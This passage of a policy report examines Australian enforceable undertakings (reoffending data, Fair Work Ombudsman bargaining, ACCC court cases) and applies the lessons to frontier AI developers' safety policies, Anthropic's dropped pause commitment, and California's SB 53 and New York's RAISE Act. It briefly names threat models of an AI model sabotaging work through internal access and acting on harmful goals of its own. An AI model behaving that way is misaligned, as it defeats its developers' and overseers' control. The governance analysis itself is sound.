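New South Wales received 67 applications for undertakings between the start of its scheme and the end of 2017, and accepted 34, about half. It accepted very few in some years, including only two in 2017. The numbers have since recovered, with SafeWork NSW listing three undertakings for 2023, seven for 2024, 12 for 2025 and six for the first part of 2026. One of the 2025 undertakings came from Multiplex, a large construction company.

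SafeWork SA's register has 40 entries from May 2015 to September 2026, between three and four a year. Those giving undertakings include a macaroni manufacturer and the state's education department. Government bodies also appear on the New South Wales list. When a government department pays a court fine, public money only moves from one account to another, so an undertaking may be more useful. But unions told Safe Work Australia's review that regulators were reluctant to pursue government bodies, and the unions might see these undertakings as further evidence of that reluctance.

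Neither regulator's list shows how many offers it has rejected in recent years, which promisors have finished their work or whether any have broken their promises. The lists therefore can't be used to calculate a breach rate or to tell whether either regulator has ever prosecuted a breach. ASIC now publishes compliance reports on most of its undertakings, so safety regulators could presumably do the same. Without such reports, a developer deciding whether to keep an AI undertaking could not learn from these cases how likely it was to be prosecuted for a breach.

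### Whether firms got into trouble again

The most direct evidence on results comes from the Centre for Work Health and Safety's analysis of enforcement records in New South Wales from 2012 to 2017. For each business that had faced enforcement, the Centre measured the time until the regulator took further action against it. It compared five kinds of enforcement, including penalty notices (on-the-spot fines) and prohibition notices (orders to stop dangerous work).

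| First enforcement | Days until 10% faced further action | Days until 20% did | Days until 30% did | Days until 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 327 | 841 | 1,171 | Not reached |
| Undertaking | 97 | 271 | 468 | Not reached |
| Penalty notice | 6 | 15 | 43 | 504 |
| Improvement notice | 7 | 30 | 69 | 425 |
| Prohibition notice | 1 | 2 | 7 | 156 |

After a year, about 90 per cent of prosecuted businesses and 75 per cent of those with undertakings had faced no further action. Both groups did significantly better than businesses that had received only notices. When a business with an undertaking did face further action, it received an improvement notice in 90 per cent of cases and a prohibition notice in the rest.

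Prosecution appeared to work better than an undertaking, but the gap between 75 and 90 per cent amounts to only four or five of the roughly 30 businesses with undertakings. Which worked better also depended on a business's record. Among businesses with no previous enforcement, none with an undertaking got into trouble again, compared with 7 per cent of those prosecuted. Among businesses with between one and nine enforcement actions a year, those prosecuted did best.

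The way the Centre measured reoffending may also have made undertakings look less effective than they were. A business with an undertaking has an assigned inspector, who may notice problems that would go unseen elsewhere. The Centre also could not separate new offences from continued action over the same incident. That might explain why a tenth of the businesses with undertakings faced further action within 97 days, when they had barely started the promised work.

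The analysis may have underestimated reoffending by prosecuted businesses. Some companies go into liquidation to avoid a penalty, and the same people then continue the business under a new name, so any later offences do not appear on the old company's record. The Centre acknowledged this possibility and described the whole analysis as preliminary.

### Regulators choose the firms most likely to comply

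Any study of undertakings has a selection problem, because companies choose to offer them and regulators choose which offers to accept. SafeWork NSW considers a company's past compliance and its ability to pay. A careful company with money to spend is therefore more likely to get an undertaking, and less likely to have another accident whatever the regulator does. A good record afterwards may not be a result of the undertaking.

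This makes the comparison with notices particularly weak. An inspector can give a prohibition notice to any business doing dangerous work, including one that has ignored every previous warning. Businesses with undertakings might have done better than businesses given notices even if they had promised nothing.

The comparison with prosecution is harder to interpret. Selection should have helped the businesses with undertakings, yet more of them got into trouble again. Prosecution may deter companies better, or the extra inspections and the liquidated companies may account for the whole difference. The Centre's figures don't show which explanation is right. Splitting businesses by their compliance history accounts for only one difference between the groups, and leaves out others such as a company's wealth and its managers' attitudes.

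A better comparison group would be companies that offered an undertaking and had it rejected. They also wanted to avoid a trial and were prepared to spend money on safety. The regulator had some reason to reject them, so they would still differ from the successful applicants, but less than a typical prosecuted company does. Regulators already hold the records of these applications. In Queensland's first four years and New South Wales's first five, about half of all applications did not end in an accepted undertaking.

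Such a study should count injuries as well as enforcement actions, which none of the three studies did. When the Centre asked safety regulators whether their approach worked, the regulators pointed to falling numbers of deaths and compensation claims. But from 2014 to 2017 undertakings made up only 0.1 per cent of enforcement actions in New South Wales, so they could hardly have caused a statewide fall. Injury rates also change with the economy and with the number of people working in dangerous industries.

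Even a well-designed study might not find an effect on serious injuries, because they are rare at any one company and there are few undertakings to compare. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, where there are only about a dozen developers and perhaps no catastrophes to count. A regulator would have to rely on indirect measures, such as whether outside testers could still get around a model's safeguards after the developer had promised to strengthen them. The first developers to offer undertakings would probably be the more cautious ones, so their good results would be weak evidence that an undertaking could restrain a developer that signed only under pressure.

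## Bargaining, accountability and court action under consumer and employment undertakings

A company usually gives an undertaking because it expects something worse if it refuses. It negotiates the terms with the regulator in private, and in most cases no judge reviews them. The undertakings that Australia's consumer and employment regulators have accepted provide evidence on whether this bargaining is fair. A few have gone to court, where the result depended heavily on the wording the two sides had agreed on.

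### Two opposite complaints

Some critics think undertakings let companies negotiate overly lenient treatment in private, which was Hayne's criticism of the banks. Others think undertakings give regulators too much power, because regulators can threaten court action to get promises that no court would order.

Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, examined both complaints in a 2004 study of the ACCC's undertakings. According to *Too Soft or Too Severe* (Hardy and Howe, 2013), Parker thought that critics overestimated how far regulators could abuse their discretion. She wanted courts to step in when a regulator had followed a seriously unfair process. For the content of undertakings, she relied more on publicity, consultation and non-binding review.

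Parker also saw undertakings as a partial form of restorative justice, in which the wrongdoer, the victims and the authorities work out together how to repair the harm. Senior managers negotiate the undertaking, so they may feel responsible for carrying it out. She did not consider undertakings a soft option if regulators used them properly. A company that has given one is "effectively on probation", but only if the regulator also takes other companies to court.

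Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, worried more about fairness. She argued that regulators should tell companies they do not have to admit anything, and should not accept promises that go beyond the regulator's statutory powers. Australia's constitution reinforces the second point because it allows only courts to punish. If an undertaking requires a large donation or a humiliating advertisement, a court might regard the term as a punishment and refuse to enforce it.

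Parker relies on publicity, which works only if outsiders can read the undertakings. When Nehme compared 18 regulators in 2020, most published them in full. But the consumer regulators in New South Wales and Queensland did not put theirs online, and the New South Wales register gave only the promisor's name, the dates, the law involved and a summary. Even the full text does not show what each side gave up to reach agreement.

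### The Fair Work Ombudsman's dilemma

The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces minimum pay and working conditions in Australia, gained the power to accept undertakings in July 2009. Its predecessor had already made three undertakings without any special statute, using deeds, which are formal private promises that a court can enforce.

Hardy and Howe reviewed all 29 undertakings the two agencies had accepted by June 2012, four of them from the same restaurant director. They interviewed about 60 of the Ombudsman's inspectors, managers and lawyers, along with a few outside employment lawyers. The Ombudsman partly funded the research and helped choose which of its staff were interviewed. Hardy and Howe had not yet interviewed employers that had given undertakings, so their study is better evidence of how the regulator bargained than of whether employers changed.

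They found some support for the complaint that undertakings were too severe. Every employer had to admit a contravention, whereas ASIC and the ACCC at that time accepted an acknowledgement of their concerns instead. Toys R Us, a retail chain, promised to give A$300,000 to charities and other organisations, with young and vulnerable workers in mind. One of the Ombudsman's lawyers said undertakings produced "deals that we wouldn't be able to get in the courts". A manager was uneasy about requiring donations and newspaper advertisements, and doubted that Parliament had intended them.

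The Ombudsman also began to limit negotiation, giving employers its terms and ten days to accept them, after which it reserved the right to sue. Earlier talks had sometimes dragged on until the evidence was stale and the workers had been repaid, which left the Ombudsman with a weak case for going to court. One manager complained that "we were getting played". Hardy and Howe warned that employers might resent terms imposed in this way and so feel less committed to keeping them.

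The evidence that undertakings were too soft was weaker. Of the 15 undertakings the Ombudsman accepted between July 2009 and June 2011, 13 came from businesses with at least 25 employees. This fits the concern that larger firms are better at negotiating to avoid court, but it does not show that small firms were treated more harshly for similar conduct. The number of court cases the Ombudsman started fell from about 78 in 2008–09 to 34 in 2011–12. Undertakings could not have replaced many of the lost cases, since the Ombudsman never accepted more than 11 in a year. Hardy and Howe thought budget cuts and new responsibilities might explain the fall.

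The Ombudsman's head had once expected to use undertakings about as often as litigation, roughly 80 times a year. The Maritime Union of Australia blamed the low number of undertakings on the severity of their terms. It told a government review that employers would keep refusing them as long as they expected a better result in court. But softening the terms would give critics more reason to say that employers were escaping punishment.

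Hardy and Howe suggested that the Ombudsman reconsider its demand for admissions and accept more undertakings with less burdensome terms. ASIC became stricter about admissions in 2021, but its undertakings were already rare, so its later figures do not show whether demanding admissions deters companies from giving undertakings.

Frontier developers are more like the banks than like a small restaurant chain, because they can afford long court cases. A regulator would find it hard to force severe terms on them in ten days. The greater risk is probably that it would accept vague promises to get a signature. The same might be true of any very large technology company, including Google, which has given the ACCC an undertaking.

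### What the Ombudsman spent and what it checked

Staff liked undertakings because they were cheaper and faster than court cases, but the savings were smaller than they might appear. Most interviewees thought the Ombudsman needed enough evidence to sue before it could negotiate, since otherwise its threat to sue would not be credible. Inspectors therefore had to investigate fairly fully whether or not the case went to court. The agency's head and a committee of senior staff then had to approve each case before negotiations could start. Some undertakings took 18 months to finish, and several inspectors said the work involved was one reason they did not use them more often.

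Hardy and Howe suggested letting senior managers approve undertakings in less serious cases. They also suggested raising the possibility of an undertaking at the start of an investigation, when it might encourage an employer to cooperate.

The Ombudsman's monitoring was more organised than that of ASIC, where the ANAO found that nobody was checking some promises. The Ombudsman had at least one person responsible for a central database of promises and reporting dates. Its undertakings also became more demanding. An early one, from a mining services company, required a self-audit within 28 days. By October 2011 the furniture chain Super A-Mart had promised to train its store managers, have a lawyer write a compliance manual and pay an outside specialist to audit it every year for three years.

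Some undertakings also bound directors and managers personally. This gave the Ombudsman someone to pursue if the company went into liquidation, and one of the Ombudsman's lawyers thought it made people take the promises more seriously. But some of these promises were very broad and had no end date, and a judge might well decline to enforce them. For example, Fueltown Motors and four people involved in running it promised that all the businesses those people managed would comply with workplace law "at all times and in all respects".

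By June 2012 the Ombudsman had not taken anyone to court for breaking an undertaking. But the Ombudsman relied heavily on employers' own reports, and Hardy and Howe did not calculate a breach rate, so the absence of court cases does not support one staff member's conclusion that undertakings were "obviously working". Hardy and Howe recommended publishing the auditors' reports so that unions and other outsiders could check them.

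If an employer broke its undertaking, the Ombudsman could ask a court to enforce it, or it could cancel the undertaking and sue over the original contravention. It could not seek a penalty for that contravention while the undertaking was in place.

### When a company wants an undertaking and the regulator refuses

In judicial review, a court decides whether an official acted lawfully, not whether the decision was wise. Nehme found that people had rarely sought judicial review of a regulator's decision to accept or reject an undertaking, and that none had succeeded. Parliament excluded such decisions by the Fair Work Ombudsman from the main judicial review statute, so a challenger would have to show that the Ombudsman had exceeded its legal authority, which is difficult.

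The lack of successful challenges is weak evidence that the bargains are fair. A company has usually had legal advice before it signs an undertaking, so it has little to complain about in court. Workers and competitors may not hear about the negotiations until they are over. Hardy and Howe point out that a court does examine the terms if the regulator sues to enforce them, but this never happens when a company keeps an unfair promise.

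In *ACCC v Apollo Optical (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2001), a Federal Court of Australia case, the ACCC sued a company that was willing to give an undertaking. Apollo, a wholesaler of sunglasses and spectacles, had given an earlier undertaking in 1997 after 16 pairs of its sunglasses failed a safety standard. According to the ACCC's register, it promised to stop selling them and to set up a compliance program. Everyone agreed that it had kept this earlier undertaking.

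Apollo broke the same standard again within eight months of the undertaking expiring. It supplied 430 pairs of fashion spectacles whose lenses had a clear viewing area 23.5 millimetres across, below the minimum of 30. Apollo started withdrawing them as soon as the ACCC contacted it, and was ready to sign another undertaking.

Justice Carr asked the ACCC why it had used the court's time. The ACCC replied that the matter involved public safety and that it had accepted several undertakings from sunglasses suppliers over five years, but the breaches had continued. The judge accepted this and agreed with an earlier ruling that the ACCC decides whether to accept an undertaking, and that the court has no role unless someone breaks one. He left open the possibility that in another case a court might consider the ACCC's refusal of an undertaking when deciding who should pay costs.

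Apollo consented to the orders, explaining that it was based in Sydney and could not afford to keep fighting a case in Perth. It had to pay refunds, publish a safety notice in a national newspaper and pay the ACCC's costs. The court also banned it for three years from supplying spectacles with too small a viewing area, and the Federal Court of Australia later corrected the ban to five years.

The case partly supports concerns about regulators' bargaining power, since a small company had no practical way to contest the ACCC's choice. But the ACCC had a good reason not to accept the same kind of promise twice. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024) explains that accepting one undertaking still does not oblige the ACCC to accept another in similar circumstances.

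Apollo's first compliance program was supposed to prevent contraventions "so far as is reasonably possible". The ACCC pointed out that Apollo did not say in its submissions that it had ever obtained a copy of the safety standard. The court ordered a much more specific program, under which Apollo had to appoint a compliance officer to check every product covered by the standard and record each check. A frontier developer could likewise maintain a general "testing program" for years without running the most important test. And if its undertaking expired after three years, it might train its most dangerous models in the fourth.

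### A promise to buy 4,137 certificates

Judges seldom have to interpret an undertaking, partly because a regulator may sue over the original conduct instead. Nehme found that regulators had also changed the terms of a range of undertakings after promisors failed to comply.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Global Green Plan Ltd* (2010) was an easy case because the company's undertaking was so precise. Global Green Plan sold a renewable energy service and agreed with its customers to buy and cancel 11,300 renewable energy certificates, each representing a unit of green power, but bought and cancelled only 7,163. In December 2009 it gave the ACCC an undertaking to make up the difference within three months. It had to buy 4,137 certificates from accredited generators at its own expense, surrender them immediately and send the ACCC documents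 to prove it.

The company did none of this. The ACCC sued about ten weeks after the deadline, and the company admitted the breach. With the company's consent, the court ordered it to buy the certificates by 30 November 2010, eight months late, and to pay the ACCC's costs.

The ACCC also asked for a declaration, a formal statement by the court that the company had broken its undertaking. It argued that the order only set out what the company had to do next, whereas a declaration would show the public that undertakings are "solemn and enforceable". The judge agreed. The company paid no penalty for the breach.

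The undertaking specified a number, a deadline and the proof required, so nobody could seriously argue about whether the company had kept it. A developer could promise to run a named test on every model above a certain size before release and send the regulator the results within a week. If it didn't, the regulator would have a similarly simple case.

### The supermarkets' fuel discounts

The large Australian supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths also sold petrol. Customers who spent at least A$30 on groceries got a discount on fuel, usually 4 cents a litre but sometimes more. The ACCC was concerned that the chains were using large discounts to draw their grocery customers away from other petrol stations.

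The ACCC says both chains gave it undertakings in December 2013, which took full effect on 1 January 2014. The wording was almost identical. One clause banned fuel discounts that the supermarkets funded "in whole or in part". The next banned any discount that was both "greater than 4 cents per litre" on a single purchase and "contingent on the past or future acquisition of other goods or services". Purchases made at the petrol station did not count as other goods or services.

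Within weeks, both chains were advertising larger savings that combined a supermarket discount with one for buying snacks or other items at the petrol station. The ACCC sued both in February 2014. Woolworths changed its offer 13 days later, and the ACCC added the new version to its case.

| Offer in 2014 | Supermarket discount | Petrol station discount | Total per litre | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
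| Woolworths, 1 January to 9 March | 4 cents for spending A$30 | 4 cents for spending A$5, only with the supermarket discount | 8 cents | Yes |
| Woolworths, from 10 March | 4 cents for spending A$30 | 4 cents for spending A$5, open to anyone | 8 cents | No |
| Coles, about 6 February to 5 March | 4 cents for spending A$30 | 10 cents for spending A$20, open to anyone | 14 cents | No |

The ACCC argued that customers could get the full discount of 8 or 14 cents only if they had shopped at the supermarket, so all of it depended on that purchase. The chains replied that each was making two separate offers, and that the undertaking allowed both.

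Judge Alan Robertson heard both cases. He rejected the chains' argument that there were two separate discounts. He measured the discount as the difference between the pump price and the price the customer paid, so all three offers exceeded 4 cents. He then had to decide whether the discount was "contingent on" a supermarket purchase, which he took to mean dependent on it.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Limited* (2014), the Federal Court of Australia found that the first offer broke the undertaking because customers could not get either part of the 8-cent discount without shopping at the supermarket. From 10 March, anyone who spent A$5 at the petrol station could get 4 cents off. Only the other 4 cents depended on a supermarket purchase, which the undertaking allowed. The court applied the same reasoning to the 14-cent discount in *Australian Competition and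 Consumer Commission v Coles Group Limited* (2014).

A Woolworths customer who qualified for both discounts saved 8 cents a litre on both 9 and 10 March, but only the 9 March sale broke the undertaking. The judge said he could understand the ACCC's aim of stopping the chains from using their grocery customers to fill their petrol stations, but the undertaking's text did not support its case. The ACCC had itself argued that a court should interpret an undertaking like a statute, beginning and ending with the text.

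The chains had pointed out that the words "in whole or in part" appeared in the clause on funding but not in the clause on contingency. If the ACCC had insisted on those words in both clauses, it would probably have won on all three offers. It could also have capped the total discount for anyone using a supermarket receipt.

The court dismissed the case against Coles and ordered the ACCC to pay Coles's costs. It held that the ACCC was entitled to declarations about Woolworths' first offer, but saw no need to order Woolworths to comply because that offer had ended. The ACCC had not asked for compensation or for Woolworths' profits from the breach. Woolworths had broken its undertaking for almost ten weeks, and the declarations did it no harm beyond bad publicity.

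The court gave judgment only seven weeks after the ACCC sued, because the parties mostly disagreed about the meaning of a clause rather than the facts. A dispute over whether a developer had tested a model properly would probably take much longer, since both sides would need expert witnesses.

A safety policy could easily contain a gap like the one in the fuel undertakings. Suppose a developer promises to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that passes a capability threshold. It then releases a model that falls just short and, separately, a software tool that lets the model do what the threshold was meant to prevent. The developer could argue, as Coles did, that each release was allowed on its own. To prevent this, the undertaking would have to require the developer to test the model together with any tools it offers for that model.

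### Other promises a court may not enforce

A court may refuse to enforce even a precisely worded promise. Hardy and Howe report that judges have sometimes refused when a term had too little connection with the conduct that led to the undertaking. For example, if a developer that had skipped a safety test agreed to fund university scholarships and later stopped paying, the regulator could have trouble persuading a court to make it continue.

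A company can keep a promise to "consider" something, like ANZ's promise about bonuses, without changing what it does. The Federal Court of Australia has held that it can accept such a promise when a company makes it directly to the court, but only if considering the matter is mandatory. Even then, a developer that had promised to consider delaying a release could hold a meeting about it, release the model the same day and still have kept its promise.

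## Safety policies AI developers write themselves, and the state laws that enforce them

The ACCC lost on two of the three fuel offers because of wording it had agreed to. A developer writes its frontier safety policy alone, decides what the wording means and can change it. California has nevertheless made it unlawful for the largest developers to break their own published frameworks, and New York has passed a similar law.

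### What the policies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four such thresholds:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts who are needed to develop new ones;
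- having enough access and autonomy, for example inside an AI company, to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating research, or dramatically speeding it up, in fields such as AI itself.

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters on its models at least as robust as the first ones it used, control who is exempt from them, and pay outsiders who find ways around them. The industry recommendations for automated research are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

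The policy leaves open which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, with its test results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

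OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

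In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI published this the day after reaching that conclusion. But it had chosen the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself, and it would also decide which safeguards were adequate.

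Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works similarly, with "critical capability levels" for severe risks. The April 2026 version added a stricter security standard and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on Google's internal judgement.

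No developer needs an outsider's consent to amend its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't veto them.

### Which promises an outsider could check

A court could enforce some of these promises much more easily than others.

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | What the developer decides |
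|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Anyone | Very little |
| Anthropic will publish policy changes by the day they take effect | Anyone | Very little |
| Anthropic will show at least 200 employees the unredacted report | Employees | Very little |
| Anthropic will get an outside review of a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model | Anyone, once a review is due | Whether the model and the redactions meet the definitions |
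| Anthropic will keep its filters at least as robust as its first ones | Outside testers, in part | Which measure of robustness to use |
| Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly ahead and cannot show that the risk is contained | Probably only insiders | Whether it is ahead and whether its argument is strong |
| OpenAI will withhold a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk | Probably only insiders | What counts as sufficient |

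In developers' safety policies, the promises that anyone could check are mostly about publishing documents. The promises that might stop a dangerous model depend on the developer's opinion, so to enforce them a regulator would have to prove that the opinion was dishonest or unreasonable.

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures rather than results. The ANAO found the opposite gap at ASIC, where reviewers assessed a company's systems but seldom checked whether it had kept its promises. An undertaking about AI safety would need a reviewer to assess the company's systems and check whether it had kept its promises.

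### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and more capable models needed higher levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

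A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted it had fallen short in a few places. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy described. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The October 2024 version changed several of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the company had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. These changes may have been sensible, but under an undertaking Anthropic would have had to report the lapses to a regulator and persuade it to relax the rules.

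Two smaller amendments followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its next safety level so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its filters, not from the few employees capable of stealing a model.

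The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released a complete rewrite of its safety policy. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when its models outpaced its safety measures. It blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

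In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

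Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and others asked why any developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause before ever having to keep it. This did not breach the policy's terms, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend them. But the critics have a strong point about the promise's purpose, since a commitment to pause matters most when pausing means falling behind, and competitors were an obvious possibility in 2023.

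A regulator might have allowed the change. ASIC may consent to a variation when circumstances have materially changed, and Anthropic could have argued that its competitors' progress met that test. The regulator could also have offered a narrower variation, such as a fixed-length delay. Anthropic's argument is a stronger objection to undertakings in general, because an undertaking binds only the company that signs it. A regulator would probably need similar promises from several developers.

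### The automated research threshold

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. An April change, for example, let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer.

The July amendment clarified the threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to play a large part in doubling the overall pace of AI progress. Under the clarification, steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which had been difficult to define.

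The amendment took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

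There is no sign that Anthropic made the July change to avoid crossing the threshold. But it redefined the threshold within days of possibly reaching it, without needing any outsider's approval. METR could at least examine unpublished data, much like an independent reviewer under an undertaking, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy's measures at this point include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, but not an automatic pause.

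Anthropic then slowed down anyway, delaying the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

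These delays count against the harshest predictions made in February, since Anthropic paused even after dropping its promise to do so. But the delays are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hopes to formalise such steps over time and wants legislation that would apply to other developers too. Until then, no law requires Anthropic to wait 14 days rather than one.

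### If a competitor moves first

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes this as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

Under the clause, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. For most of these conditions, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. Google's February 2025 version was looser. Google said its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

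Anthropic's current policy has a different kind of clause, which can require more caution. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it does not yet match them. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers have similarly capable models but uneven safeguards.

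A regulator could accept a competitor clause in an undertaking if the developer had to apply for a variation before relying on it. The developer would then have to show that the competitor's system was as dangerous as the developer claimed.

### How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct, using a detailed scoring system based on eight commitments that companies first made in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

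The scores reflect what companies have published, not how often they broke their commitments. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have reasons to stay quiet about security. The scores also predate the policies of 2026, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They still show how little an outsider can learn about voluntary commitments from public sources, which is a reason to give someone the power to demand documents.

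### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above US$500 million in the previous year.

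A large developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover certain topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer could choose a very high threshold and still comply.

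The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It can make the change without anyone's permission and before telling the public.

Analysts for the California Legislature summarised the penalty as up to US$1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a developer that fails to publish the required documents, makes a statement the law forbids or does not comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company covered, US$1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations would add up.

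Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach of California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify what they claim. The public sees only part of that verification, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks of internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state's own annual reports begin only in January 2027, and the report on incidents will combine and anonymise them.

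SB 53 may enforce a different document from the safety policy that most people read. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI has also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said then that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

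This lets a developer put its firmest promises in the legal document and its more ambitious ones elsewhere. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could not freely lie about its voluntary policy. But breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy would not in itself breach the duty to follow the framework. A regulator negotiating an undertaking would need to specify which document and version it was making binding.

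### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The amended RAISE Act also covers developers with revenue above US$500 million and requires them to publish and follow a framework. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to US$1 million for a first violation and up to US$3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, which gives New York a more specialised supervisor than California has. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet.

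The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to US$10 million for a first violation and US$30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban, so New York will hold developers to their own frameworks instead of a state standard.

### Allegations and enforcement in 2026

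In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

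This resembles the dispute over the supermarkets' fuel discounts, except that California had no say in OpenAI's wording, and OpenAI could amend it afterwards.

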